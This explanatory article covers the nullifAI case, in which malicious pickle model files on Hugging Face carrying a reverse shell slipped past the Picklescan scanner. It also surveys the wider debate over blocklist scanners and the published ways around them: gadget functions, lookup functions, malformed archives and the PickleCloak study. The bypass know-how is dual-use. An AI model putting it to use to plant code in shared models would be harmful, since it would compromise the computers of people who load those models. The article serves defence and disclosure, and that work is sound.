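# nullifAI and the limits of pickle scanning on Hugging Face

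## How pickle files run code and how Hugging Face scans them

nullifAI is a technique for getting a malicious AI model past the security scanner of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing such models. The security firm ReversingLabs described it in February 2025, after its researchers came upon two models whose broken files still ran an attacker's code when somebody loaded them. The site's scanner, a program by the name of Picklescan, had flagged neither as unsafe. Hugging Face took the models down and repaired Picklescan, but the argument that followed was about something harder to repair: Picklescan relies on a list of forbidden functions, and its critics doubt that such a list can ever be long enough.

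Hugging Face is a model hub, a website where people publish trained models for others to download. A trained model is mostly numbers, called weights, and finding good values for them can take weeks on expensive hardware. The weights disappear from memory when the program stops, so developers save them to a file. Anyone with the file can use the model, or train it a little further for their own task, without repeating the original training. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that each hold a model's files and their history) on the site in November 2026.

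Serialization is writing an object in memory out to a file, and deserialization is rebuilding the object from that file. PyTorch, the Python library many researchers use to build and train models, does these with `torch.save` and `torch.load`. By default, both use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle is convenient because researchers seldom want to save just one array of numbers. They usually keep the weights in a dictionary that links each layer's name to its array, and they may also save settings, a record of training progress, or data structures they designed themselves. Pickle accepts nearly all of this, so nobody has to design a file format first. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) illustrates this with lists, dictionaries and custom structures.

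Pickle spread along with PyTorch. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports more than 200,000 public PyTorch models on Hugging Face. Newer formats such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their description, have since replaced pickle in many cases, but pickle is still used. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%). Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

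An ordinary PyTorch file is not a bare pickle. Since version 1.6.0, `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive, and anyone can unzip one and look. Inside is a file called `data.pkl`, which is the pickle; a folder called `data`, with the raw numbers in separate files; and two small entries that record the byte order and a version number. `torch.load` opens the archive, runs the pickle to rebuild the dictionary and whatever else the researcher saved, and connects the result to the numbers in the folder. In a model of several gigabytes the pickle may be a tiny fraction of the whole, but it is the part with instructions in it. (Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has by default used a restricted loader, which refuses any import outside an approved set. Users can switch it off.)

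### The pickle machine

The developers of CPython, the standard implementation of Python, describe a pickle in their source code as a program for a small virtual machine. The program is a sequence of single instructions called opcodes, some with a piece of text or a number attached. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, and opcodes add and remove objects at the top. It also has a memo, a numbered store for objects that the program will use again.

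The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so a pickle that used only its own opcodes could do very little good or harm. It can do much more because it can import and call Python functions.

A pickle calls a Python function in two steps. First, the opcode GLOBAL names a module (a file or package of Python code) and a function or class inside it. Python loads the module and puts that function or class on the stack. A function or class fetched this way is called an import. A newer opcode, STACK_GLOBAL, does the same but takes the two names from the stack, where earlier opcodes put them. Second, the opcode REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

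Here is a complete 29-byte pickle in the oldest and most readable version of the format. It only prints a greeting.

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

The opcodes are the characters `c`, `(`, `S`, `t`, `R` and the final full stop; the rest is text that belongs to them. This is what happens to the stack when Python loads the file:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
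|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL (`c`) | Fetches the function `print` from the module `builtins` | `print` |
| MARK (`(`) | Puts down a marker, to show where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
| STRING (`S`) | Adds the text `'hello'` | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| TUPLE (`t`) | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of arguments and discards the marker | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| REDUCE (`R`) | Calls `print` with the bundle, so that "hello" appears on the screen, and keeps the return value | `None` |
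| STOP (`.`) | Hands the top object to whoever loaded the file, and ends | empty |

Loading the file produces `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because `print` doesn't return anything, so the file is useless as a saved object. But the fifth opcode printed the greeting before the machine reached STOP, and a later error could not have undone that.

If a function that passes commands to the operating system replaces `print`, the same six opcodes run a command chosen by the file's author on the computer of whoever opens the file. Python's *pickle* documentation includes a harmless example of this, below a warning to unpickle only trusted data.

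A pickle stores a function's name but not its code, so an attacker can only call functions that are already on the victim's machine. These include Python's `exec` and `eval`, which run program text given to them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates how a pickle can import `exec` and pass it a string containing any program. Scanning is still possible because the file must contain the import of `exec`, which a reader can find by looking for it.

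Harmless pickle files also contain many GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes, so the opcodes alone are not evidence of malice. For example, PyTorch commonly keeps a model's weights in an `OrderedDict`, a class from Python's standard library, and the pickle has to import and call that class to rebuild one. Qin and colleagues list other opcodes that can import or run code: several that create objects from an imported class, one (BUILD) that can call a method while it restores an object's state, and three that fetch an import by a number in a registry instead of by name.

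Python's developers knew about this risk. When they released Python 2.3 in 2003, they removed the loader's existing safety checks and gave up, as the CPython source puts it, "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. They had done no security analysis that could guarantee safety, and saw no use that would justify one. The format suited people who were loading their own files, but on a hub, anybody can upload files for anybody else to download. ReversingLabs points out that accepting pickles only from trusted sources conflicts with the idea of an open platform.

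### What Picklescan does

Picklescan reads the program without running it. Python's standard library includes a tool for this, `pickletools`, which lists each opcode in a pickle with its argument and position. If the file is a PyTorch archive, Picklescan first looks inside the ZIP for the pickle. Then it collects the imports. The names follow directly after a GLOBAL opcode, but for STACK_GLOBAL the scanner has to work out which two strings would be on top of the stack when the opcode runs. In the example above, it would find one import, `print` from `builtins`.

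The scanner then compares the harvest with its lists. A blocklist is a list of forbidden imports, with everything else let through (many authors write "denylist" or "blacklist"). An allowlist is a list of permitted imports, with everything else refused or flagged. The difference lies in what happens to a function that nobody has considered. Picklescan carries a list of each kind, which is why Qin and colleagues class it as a hybrid, and it gives one of three verdicts on an import:

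- harmless, if the import is on the list of safe ones;
- dangerous, if it is on the blocklist;
- suspicious, if it is on neither, which in practice means unknown.

The *picklescan* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives an example of the "dangerous" verdict. The user scans a Hugging Face model named "totally-harmless-model", and the scanner reports an import of `eval`, one infected file and one dangerous import. The program returns code 0 if it finds no malware, 1 if it finds some and 2 if the scan fails. A failed scan gives no verdict on the file, but someone watching only for alarms could easily mistake it for a clean result.

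Hugging Face labels pickle files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". Only an import on the blocklist makes a file "unsafe", while an import missing from the safe list makes it "caution". Of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues collected from popular repositories, 8,859 had a result from the site's scanner, which labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 had no valid result. About a third of the scanned files were therefore labelled "caution", and users who see that label so often have little reason to stop at it. This is probably why people on both sides of the dispute call Picklescan a blocklist scanner, even though it also has a safe list.

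The method works only if the blocklist includes the functions that attackers use and the scanner reads a file exactly as the loader will. JFrog calls the second condition a crucial premise, since attackers can hide code in any difference between what Picklescan parses and what PyTorch loads. Hugging Face does not promise either condition. In *Pickle Scanning*, it tells users that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it does not actively audit Python packages for safety, and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

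Matthieu Maitre of Microsoft started Picklescan as an open-source project. Hugging Face had already written an internal tool that did the same thing, but it chose to contribute to Picklescan instead of maintaining two scanners. The site scans each pickle file on upload, lists its imports beside the file, and highlights any that look suspicious.

### The other scanners on the site

Picklescan's result is one of several that visitors can see. Hugging Face also runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program from Cisco, each time somebody commits a change. ClamAV looks for conventional malware, and Cisco has extended it to detect deserialization risks in common model files, including those ending in `.pt` and `.pkl`. Cisco now provides the scanning for every public file on the site. Hugging Face's older documentation, which says ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, is out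 of date.

Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, supply scanners made for models. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks for known ways of exploiting pickle and other model formats, such as that of Keras, another machine-learning library. It also draws on reports from a community of bounty hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog (2025) announced its scanner on 4 March, a month after nullifAI became public. The scanner parses any code it finds in a model file and checks whether the code does anything malicious. This is meant to reduce false alarms, because code inside model weights is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face.

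VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, joined Hugging Face's scanning partners in October 2025. It checks files against its large database of known malware. According to Carreira and Quintero in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, it covers more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. In July 2026, the security menu of Hugging Face's documentation still listed the earlier partners, Protect AI and JFrog, alongside pickle scanning and the general malware scan.

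When the malware scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors to the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. A missing badge can mean that the file is queued, that the scan is still running or, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, that the scan ended in an error. The results on a file's page may not be independent of each other. When VirusTotal (2025) announced the partnership, it was adding support for several specialised model scanners to its own service, including Picklescan.

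## The nullifAI models and the repair of Picklescan

The two models were in separate repositories on Hugging Face. A user called `glockr1` owned one of them, `ballr7`. The other was named with a long row of zeros and belonged to `who-r-u0000`. Neither name copied or slightly misspelled that of a popular model, which attackers often do so that people download theirs by mistake. ReversingLabs published its findings on 6 February 2025. The report, by its researcher Karlo Zanki, lists four malicious files, two from each repository.

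The company found the models with its commercial product, Spectra Assure, which has rules to flag pickle files that can do things a model rarely needs to do. The files matched three of these rules because they could execute code, start new processes and open network connections. The researchers then extracted the pickles from their archives, disassembled them into opcodes, and found a Python program at the beginning of each.

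The program was a reverse shell. A shell is a program that passes typed commands to the operating system. Firewalls and home routers usually block attackers who try to connect to a shell on someone else's computer. With a reverse shell, the victim's computer opens the connection to a machine the attacker controls, then runs whatever commands come back. Most firewalls allow this because ordinary web browsing also starts with an outgoing connection. The attacker can then read files, copy passwords or install more software, with the same rights as the person who loaded the model. In both models, the shell adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to an internet address written into the file.

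An invalid instruction follows shortly after this program, so loading the pickle ends in an error and the user gets no model. A file like this is a broken pickle. The instructions before the invalid one still run, so the shell has already tried to connect by the time the error message appears.

ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face's security team removed them in less than 24 hours. ReversingLabs also told the team about a weakness in Picklescan, which it had found while working out why the site had not flagged either model as "unsafe".

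### Two ways past the scanner

The models had two unusual features, and either one could have got them past Picklescan.

The uploader had packed the nullifAI models as 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP format. Picklescan didn't support 7z, so it probably never reached the pickle data. ReversingLabs thinks this is the likely reason Picklescan didn't flag them.

The 7z format also made the models much less dangerous, because `torch.load` cannot open it either. To start the reverse shell, a victim would have had to unpack the archive with another program and then load the pickle separately, which someone who only wanted a working model would be unlikely to do.

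The other feature was the broken pickle. If Picklescan never opened the archives, the break did not help these files get past it. But the break prompted the researchers to test separately what Picklescan would do if it reached such a pickle.

Accounts of the case tend to conflate the corrupt pickle files with the 7z archives. In its press release, ReversingLabs wrote that attackers had used corrupt pickle files to evade detection, and left out the 7z archives. The company's technical report is more reliable on this point. It also leaves open whether the uploader broke the pickles on purpose. A clumsy attempt to insert code into an existing pickle could have caused the same damage.

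### The one-byte test

For the test, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that creates a text file and writes a few words in it, so anyone can check whether the code ran by looking for the file. The researchers then made a second version with one extra byte, the letter `X`, just before the final STOP opcode.

`X` is the opcode BINUNICODE, which adds text to the stack. Four bytes giving the length of the text should follow it, and then the text. In the altered file only one byte follows, the full stop that used to be the STOP opcode. The pickle machine reads it as the first byte of the length, reaches the end of the file, and reports an error.

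| File | Result from Picklescan | Result of loading the file |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pickle | A security warning | The text file appeared |
| Broken pickle, one byte longer | An error, with no dangerous function reported | The text file appeared, and then loading failed |

The same thing happens with the 29-byte greeting from the previous section. If somebody inserts an `X` before its last full stop, Python still fetches `print` and displays "hello", then reaches the `X` and fails with an error message.

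Picklescan misjudged the broken file because it processed the file in a different order from Python's loader. According to ReversingLabs, Picklescan first checked that the whole pickle was valid, and looked for dangerous functions only if it was. The loader executes each opcode as it reads it, without first checking the whole file. Picklescan's order would be reasonable for a format that holds only data, where a program can reject a damaged file before using any of it.

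The forbidden function was in the readable part of the file and already on the blocklist (Picklescan had flagged it in the valid version), but the scanner stopped before it compared anything with the list. The fault was in how Picklescan read files, not in a missing blocklist entry, so the repair did not require adding to the blocklist. A scanner with a perfect list could have had the same fault.

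Picklescan printed an error for the broken file and did not report it as clean. Arguably, the real mistake was to let a file through after a failed scan, and a hub should treat every failure as an alarm. That rule would have caught the broken pickle without any change to the scanner's code. But about 7% of the pickle files that Qin and colleagues later collected had no valid result from the site's scanner. If most of those were failed scans of harmless files, the rule would have put a warning on hundreds of widely used files.

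### The repair

By the time ReversingLabs published its report, Hugging Face had changed Picklescan to identify threats in broken pickles. The change was probably in version 0.0.19, the only release between the day ReversingLabs reported the models and the day it published its report. The release history on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, lists version 0.0.18 on 10 November 2024, 0.0.19 on 29 January 2025 and 0.0.20 on 12 February. Picklescan's release notes for the next five versions do not mention broken pickles, which is consistent with the change having been made in 0.0.19. However, Hugging Face could have been running newer code on its site than it had released.

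With such a repair, a scanner that reaches an invalid instruction keeps the opcodes it has read so far, collects the imports from them, and compares those with its lists as usual. In the one-byte test, it would find and report the forbidden function even though it could not read the end of the file. This is enough for a broken pickle because the loader executes nothing after the error, so if the scanner stops at the same opcode as the loader, it has read every import that the loader can run.

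ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, had the same problem. In August 2025, GitHub user ready-research proposed a similar change to it, crediting Picklescan as the inspiration. The patch would delay the error until ModelScan had extracted the imports from the readable part of the file. ready-research reported that the patch raised ModelScan's detection rate for malicious pickles from about 36% to about 100%. But the patch also extended ModelScan's list of unsafe functions and improved its handling of damaged ZIP archives, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from detecting broken pickles.

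Picklescan added support for 7z archives later, in version 0.0.20, and the release notes for that version list no other change. It came out six days after ReversingLabs publicly described the 7z packing. Until then, the newest release had a fix for the broken pickles but not for the archive format, which ReversingLabs thought was the more likely reason for the missed detection. The delay probably did little damage, because `torch.load` could not open 7z archives.

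Together the two changes dealt with both features of the nullifAI models, but they did not guarantee that Picklescan would read every other file as far as the loader does. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) gives an example in which Picklescan meets an error before it reaches the forbidden import, while Python loads the whole file without error. Picklescan now keeps the imports it finds before an error, but in this file there are none, so it again reports no infected files. GitLab lists another flaw in Picklescan, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, which the developers fixed in version 0.0.27 in August 2025.

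### Who made the models, and whether they did any harm

Nobody has publicly established who uploaded the models or whether anyone loaded one. Tomislav Pericin, a co-founder of ReversingLabs, said the files "appear to be 'proof of concept' rather than active threats". The details mostly support him, since an attacker looking for victims would have wanted a more attractive name than a row of zeros and a file that PyTorch could open.

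On the other hand, a proof of concept doesn't need a working reverse shell; ReversingLabs' own demonstration only wrote a text file. The uploader may have been a security researcher testing the site's defences or an attacker preparing for a larger attack, and the files would look much the same in either case.

Some press coverage went beyond the evidence. heise online's *Hugging Face*, a German news report on the case, refers to reverse shells opened on "infected systems". ReversingLabs showed what the code would do on a computer that loaded it but did not document an infected computer.

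ReversingLabs sells Spectra Assure, a competitor to the free scanner it criticised. Its report explains how Spectra Assure caught what Picklescan missed, and ends by inviting readers who still need pickle to contact the company. This is little reason to doubt the one-byte test, which anyone with Python and an old copy of Picklescan can repeat in a few minutes. Hugging Face evidently took the finding seriously enough to change the code.

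Spectra Assure's success with these two models does not show that it would work better than Picklescan across a whole hub, because ReversingLabs gives no false alarm rate (the share of harmless files that a scanner flags as malicious). Spectra Assure flagged the models because of what their code could do, and ReversingLabs concedes that code with these abilities is not always malicious. The company advises developers to document and approve any such code and to keep it in a separate file from the model's weights. This is sensible, but many existing models were not built this way, and a scanner that flags abilities will flag some harmless models too.

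### A larger campaign under the same name

Tech Jacks Solutions also uses the name nullifAI for a much larger, coordinated attack in spring 2026 on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for AI agents. It gives a "reported" figure of about 341 malicious entries on ClawHub and mentions hundreds of models on Hugging Face. The method it describes, pickle files in 7z archives, is the same as in 2025.

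ReversingLabs, which coined the name nullifAI, used it only for two repositories on Hugging Face and did not mention ClawHub. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source infrastructure software, uses the name in the same way. Its *nullifAI* records that two malicious pickles were found in February 2025 and removed within 24 hours, and that Picklescan was repaired.

The reported method is also a reason for doubt, because Picklescan had supported 7z archives for more than a year by the spring of 2026, and 7z packing alone should no longer have hidden hundreds of models from it. Somebody may have found a new way to make it work, or the write-up may have combined separate incidents under the name nullifAI. Tech Jacks Solutions also treats a vulnerability in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software, as part of the same pattern, although a flaw in a program that loads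 pickles is different from a malicious model on a hub. A large attack may well have happened in 2026, but its connection to the two models of 2025 remains unconfirmed.

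## The case that a blocklist cannot be made adequate

Security researchers who write about Picklescan hold three views: that blocklists are inherently inadequate, that an imperfect scan is still worth running, and that the remedy is allowlists or safer file formats. These views overlap, since people who reject blocklists usually want a replacement.

Three security companies have put the case against blocklists most bluntly. ReversingLabs calls them a basic security feature that is "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* (2024) has "blocklists are NOT good security". Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that an effective blocklist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is "impossible in practice". (Trail of Bits has a stake in this, because it develops Fickling, a rival scanner with an allowlist.)

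The case rests on two arguments. First, any function in any installed library might be open to misuse, so a blocklist will always miss some dangerous functions. Second, the scanner and the loader parse files with different code, so a file can fail to parse in the scanner and still load on a user's computer. The fix made after nullifAI dealt with one kind of misread file but did not address gaps in the blocklist.

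### Functions missing from the list

A blocklist can easily name the handful of Python functions that directly run program text or operating-system commands, but other functions call them. A debugger, for instance, has to run the program that a developer wants to inspect, so it contains a method that executes whatever text it receives. A pickle that imports this method can do everything it could do with `exec`, without importing `exec`. Such a method is a gadget, an ordinary library function that is not on the blocklist but that an attacker can use to do what a forbidden function does.

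Checkmarx found this gadget in Python's built-in debugger. The company's first attempt failed because PyTorch was saving files in an old version of the pickle format. That version reached the method through `getattr`, a function on the blocklist. In a newer version, the file could name the method directly, and Picklescan missed it. Checkmarx told Picklescan's maintainer, who promptly blocked the debugger and two other modules, and Hugging Face soon deployed the change. Checkmarx then found another gadget in `asyncio`, a standard module for running several tasks at once, and the maintainer blocked that too. To show that the problem would remain even if the list covered all of Python, the company made a pickle that called PyTorch's own loading function on a second pickle.

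According to Trail of Bits, a pickle is harmless only if none of its imports can run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of deserialization. A complete blocklist would have to cover every function that can do any of these, even indirectly. The company tested the scanners on Hugging Face with a pickle that fetched a different, attacker-controlled model from the internet, and none of them flagged it.

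A function that looks up other functions by name is a bigger problem than an ordinary gadget, because it gives access to everything on the blocklist at once. The pickle imports the lookup function and calls it with the name, as text, of the function the attacker wants. REDUCE leaves the returned function on the stack, and another REDUCE calls it. If the greeting in the first section worked this way, `print` would be in the file only as text, like "hello". Picklescan compares imports with its lists and does not examine text arguments, so it would report the lookup function but not `print`.

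Python's standard library contains such a function, and Picklescan let it through in every version up to 1.0.3. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-3490 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026) rates it 10 out of 10 for severity and lists a dozen forbidden functions that a pickle could reach this way without Picklescan flagging it. Version 1.0.4 blocks the lookup function, but the advisory warns that this isn't enough because other standard functions may do the same job. It suggests searching the text arguments for anything that resembles a function's name, treating unknown imports as dangerous, or switching to an allowlist.

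Nobody seems to have used the flaw in an attack. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-3490 (GCVE-0-2026-3490)* (2026) includes a June 2026 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that recorded only a proof of concept.

### Files that the scanner misreads

A longer blocklist would not help with a file that the scanner cannot read. The broken pickle was one example, and others involve either the archive around a pickle or the pickle itself.

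PyTorch opens ZIP archives with customised code, while Picklescan uses the stricter ZIP module in Python's standard library. If someone slightly damages an archive, Picklescan may be unable to open and scan it, even though a victim can still load the model in PyTorch.

Inside the pickle, the difference can come from a simple programming mistake. When Picklescan searched backwards for the two names that STACK_GLOBAL would use, it skipped the first position in the program. An attacker who put one of the names there could make the scan end in an error. The developers fixed this flaw in version 0.0.27.

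A subtler bypass relies on the "magic number" by which PyTorch recognises some of its files. PyTorch gets this number by running a small pickle, while Picklescan looked for an integer written among the opcodes. As GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) explains, an attacker could write a pickle that calculated the number during loading, so that PyTorch recognised the file and Picklescan didn't. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.3. A scanner can't safely get the number as PyTorch does, because it would have to run the code it is checking, but it can keep scanning a file when it finds no magic number.

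### The PickleCloak study

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) looked systematically for both kinds of weakness, using a set of tools called PickleCloak. It tested four scanners: Picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, and the Picklescan and Protect AI services on Hugging Face.

They first looked at how programs come to load pickles. Of the 43 machine-learning frameworks they examined, five could end up loading one: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. These five had 22 loading paths in total, each with its own combination of archives and compression. Joblib alone can load pickles in six compressed forms, and PyTorch still opens an old archive format that it stopped writing years ago. For each path, the researchers put an obviously forbidden function into a file, so a scanner that missed it must have failed to read the file. On 19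 of the 22 paths, all four scanners missed it. Protect AI's scanner did best, but it handled only three paths, and not all of them completely.

Next, the researchers applied the idea behind the broken pickle systematically. They searched the scanners' code, and the libraries it relied on, for places where a scan would stop with an error. They then built files to trigger each error and checked whether the frameworks would still load them. Nine errors worked, six of them in Python's ZIP module, and seven of the nine worked against all four scanners. Because scanners can share a library, one malformed archive can stop several of them at once.

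The researchers searched for gadgets in Python's standard library and three popular packages, NumPy, SymPy and pandas. Installing PyTorch also installs NumPy and SymPy, so an attacker can expect to find them on a victim's computer. The researchers first found 1,785 functions that contained a dangerous call, then kept the 447 in which the caller could control that call's input. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote test code for these candidates, and a program ran it and sent any error message back to the model for another try. This produced 104 working gadgets, and the researchers found another 29 by hand, for a total of 133. About half could run any code an attacker chose, and most of the others could read or write files.

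Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the gadgets. Both versions of Picklescan missed 98%, and ModelScan missed practically all of them.

The figure for Hugging Face's Picklescan reflects a stricter standard than it might appear to. The study apparently counted a gadget as missed unless the scanner flagged it as dangerous, even if the service had marked it as unknown. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that users stop heeding such a common warning, and that many gadgets have innocent-looking names anyway. Their criticism of the warning is fair, but marking a gadget as unknown is still different from reporting it as clean.

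The numbers are also somewhat old, since Liu and colleagues published the same counts in an August 2025 preprint and several vendors have since acted on them. Protect AI paid the researchers $12,000 in bug bounties and blocked the gadgets they had reported. Keras closed one of the loading paths. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, replied that the path in their software was an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one path in NeMo but postponed work on another for a year because it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". Scanner developers therefore have to support some awkward formats that framework developers will not give up.

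In December 2025 the researchers also checked the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for these techniques and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would have trouble getting a malicious model into the top 100, and most known malicious models had fewer than 200 downloads.

### The record of repairs

ReversingLabs ended its report on nullifAI by predicting that more ways past the scanners were "just waiting to be found". Others began publishing them within three weeks. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws from early 2025, and JFrog reported three more that June. The table sorts these seven flaws and CVE-2026-3490 by the argument each supports. The version numbers come from stack.watch's *Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, a running list of the scanner's published flaws, and from the companies' accounts.

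| Flaw | Reported in | Kind | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocklist did not include `pip`, Python's package installer, which can fetch and run an attacker's package | Sonatype | Gap in the list | 0.0.21 blocks `pip` |
| Picklescan skipped pickles with unusual file extensions inside a model archive | Sonatype | Misread file | 0.0.22 scans them too |
| A file had different names in two parts of a ZIP archive, and the scan crashed | Sonatype | Misread file | 0.0.23 copes with the mismatch |
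| Changed settings in a ZIP header hid the pickle from the scanner | Sonatype | Misread file | 0.0.23 copes with the changed settings |
| A bare pickle had a PyTorch file extension, so Picklescan tried to read it as an archive and failed | JFrog | Misread file | 0.0.31 handles the wrong extension |
| A wrong checksum in a ZIP archive stopped the scan, while PyTorch ignored it | JFrog | Misread file | 0.0.31 continues despite the error |
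| An entry for a module did not cover the modules inside it | JFrog | Gap in the list | 0.0.31 extends entries to submodules |
| A lookup function could reach any forbidden function | OSV | Gap in the list | 1.0.4 blocks the lookup function |

The submodule flaw JFrog found is a borderline case, because the dangerous module, `asyncio`, was already on the blocklist. The maintainer had added it after hearing from Checkmarx. But Picklescan compared module names exactly, so it rated an import from a module inside `asyncio` "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". The fix, which Corgea's *Picklescan is Vulnerable to Unsafe Globals Check Bypass through Subclass Imports* reproduces, changed the matching rule and so improved every entry that covers a whole module.

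Most repairs to the list are much narrower. GCVE's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) shows a typical one from December 2025, which added one line to block one function. The list already blocked two methods of a profiler, a tool that measures how fast a program runs, but until version 1.0.4 Picklescan did not block another function in the same module that also runs code. NumPy was handled similarly that month, when OSV's *GHSA-3329-ghmp-jmv5* (2025) reported a dangerous function and, a day later, OSV's *GHSA-6556-fwc2-fg2p* (2025) reported another in the same module.

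The list still had large gaps in 2026. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reported that the blocklist in version 1.0.3 lacked at least seven modules that could run commands or code. All were in Python's standard library, where one would expect a blocklist to be most complete. According to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In picklescan*, the list then had about 60 entries, and no version had ever blocked the missing modules.

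By June 2026, stack.watch listed 22 flaws in Picklescan. Sorted in the same way, 15 were gaps in the blocklist and seven were errors in reading files, though one of the 15, which involves a hidden call to `eval`, could arguably go either way. Up to and including version 0.0.31, the developers fixed six reading errors and six gaps. After that, they fixed nine gaps and only one reading error.

The count is only weak evidence that Picklescan now reads files almost correctly while its blocklist remains inadequate, because researchers report what they look for and automated tools have made gadgets easy to find. *PickleFuzzer* has also found more files that Picklescan misreads.

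### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders of blocklists can point out that all 22 flaws have a fix. JFrog, although it found three of them, argues that a "well-maintained blacklist" backed by a dedicated research team is the best compromise, because a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to turn it off. JFrog sells such a service, but its argument still deserves an answer. Antivirus companies have relied on incomplete lists of known threats for decades, and few people consider their products useless for that reason.

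Some evidence also suggests that the scanners have caught up with PickleCloak. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026), which is mainly about a newer attack, reports that six of eight scanners detected a sample from the study by July 2026. But this was one sample, and at least three of the six detections did not come from a list of forbidden imports. PyTorch's restricted loader uses an allowlist, another tool runs the file and checks its requests to the operating system against a list of forbidden ones, and Hugging Face's Picklescan caught the sample because the sample's imports were not on its safe list.

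Pradhan and colleagues also ran a larger test with 57 of PickleCloak's gadget files. Picklescan detected seven and ModelScan none, while PyTorch's restricted loader and Fickling stopped all 57. The test used Picklescan 0.0.32, and later releases block many more functions, so the current version would probably do better. But version 0.0.32 came out after the PickleCloak preprint and still missed 50 files made with published gadgets.

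The evidence supports different conclusions about the two arguments. Defenders seem able to keep up with files that scanners misread, because the number of loading paths is limited and one fix usually covers a whole class of files. A scanner could also reuse more of the loader's code for reading files, which would remove many of the differences in how the two read them.

The critics are right that gaps in the list are a flaw in the approach itself. The defender has to find every gadget in every version of every library that a user might have installed, while the attacker needs only one. Picklescan is open source, so an attacker can test gadgets against it privately and upload a file only when the scan comes back clean. Defenders can run PickleCloak too, and blocking all 133 of its gadgets would be worthwhile. But the study covered only four collections of code, and 13 of the gadgets relied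 on dangerous functions that the researchers had not thought to list for the tool. A longer blocklist makes an attack take more effort, but the absence of listed functions still doesn't show that a file is safe.

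## The case for scanning anyway, and for allowlists and safer formats

Hugging Face doesn't claim that Picklescan can prove a file safe. When it announced a partnership with Wiz, a security company, Hugging Face wrote that it could ban pickle files, do nothing about them, or allow them while reducing the risk as far as practicable. It chose the third option. It argued that researchers know the risks and use pickle anyway, often for tests and other low-risk work where a familiar format matters more to them than a secure one.

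Scanning is only part of this middle course. Hugging Face began working with Protect AI in October 2024, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. It also advises users to load models only from people they trust. Uploaders can sign their changes cryptographically, although Hugging Face admits that a signature shows where a file came from, not that it is safe. ReversingLabs thinks the middle course will be hard to follow because pickle's designers gave no thought to security. That is a good reason to avoid pickle, but a hub still has to decide what to do while people use it.

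### What a ban would cost

How disruptive a ban would be depends on whether it covers old files or only new ones. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that 44.9% of popular repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. The later count by Qin and colleagues gives only 9.3%, but the gap reflects a difference in samples rather than a collapse in pickle use. The earlier study included repositories of any age with at least 1,000 downloads a month, while the later one included only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most developers of popular new models seem to have stopped using pickle, but people still download the old files.

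A ban on all pickle files would have been very disruptive in March 2025. Repositories with no other format had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Another 1.7 billion monthly downloads came from repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors. A ban would mostly have removed a spare copy from these, though some older software may still need the pickle version.

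Banning only new pickle uploads would be much less disruptive. Judging by the 9.3%, it would affect about one in eleven popular new repositories. Hugging Face's argument against a ban is still reasonable for old files but has become weaker for new ones.

### What the scanner catches, and what it flags by mistake

Picklescan detects ordinary malware much better than it detects the gadgets in the PickleCloak study. Pradhan and colleagues tried it on 85 malicious files from MalHug, a collection that other researchers had gathered from Hugging Face, and it detected 84. It had found only seven of PickleCloak's 57 gadget files. Many of the MalHug files simply call `exec`, which most scanners look for. The best argument for scanning anyway is that many attackers don't use gadgets, and a simple check stops them. The MalHug result probably overstates how much malware picklescan catches, though, since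 a collection of known malware cannot include files that nobody has caught.

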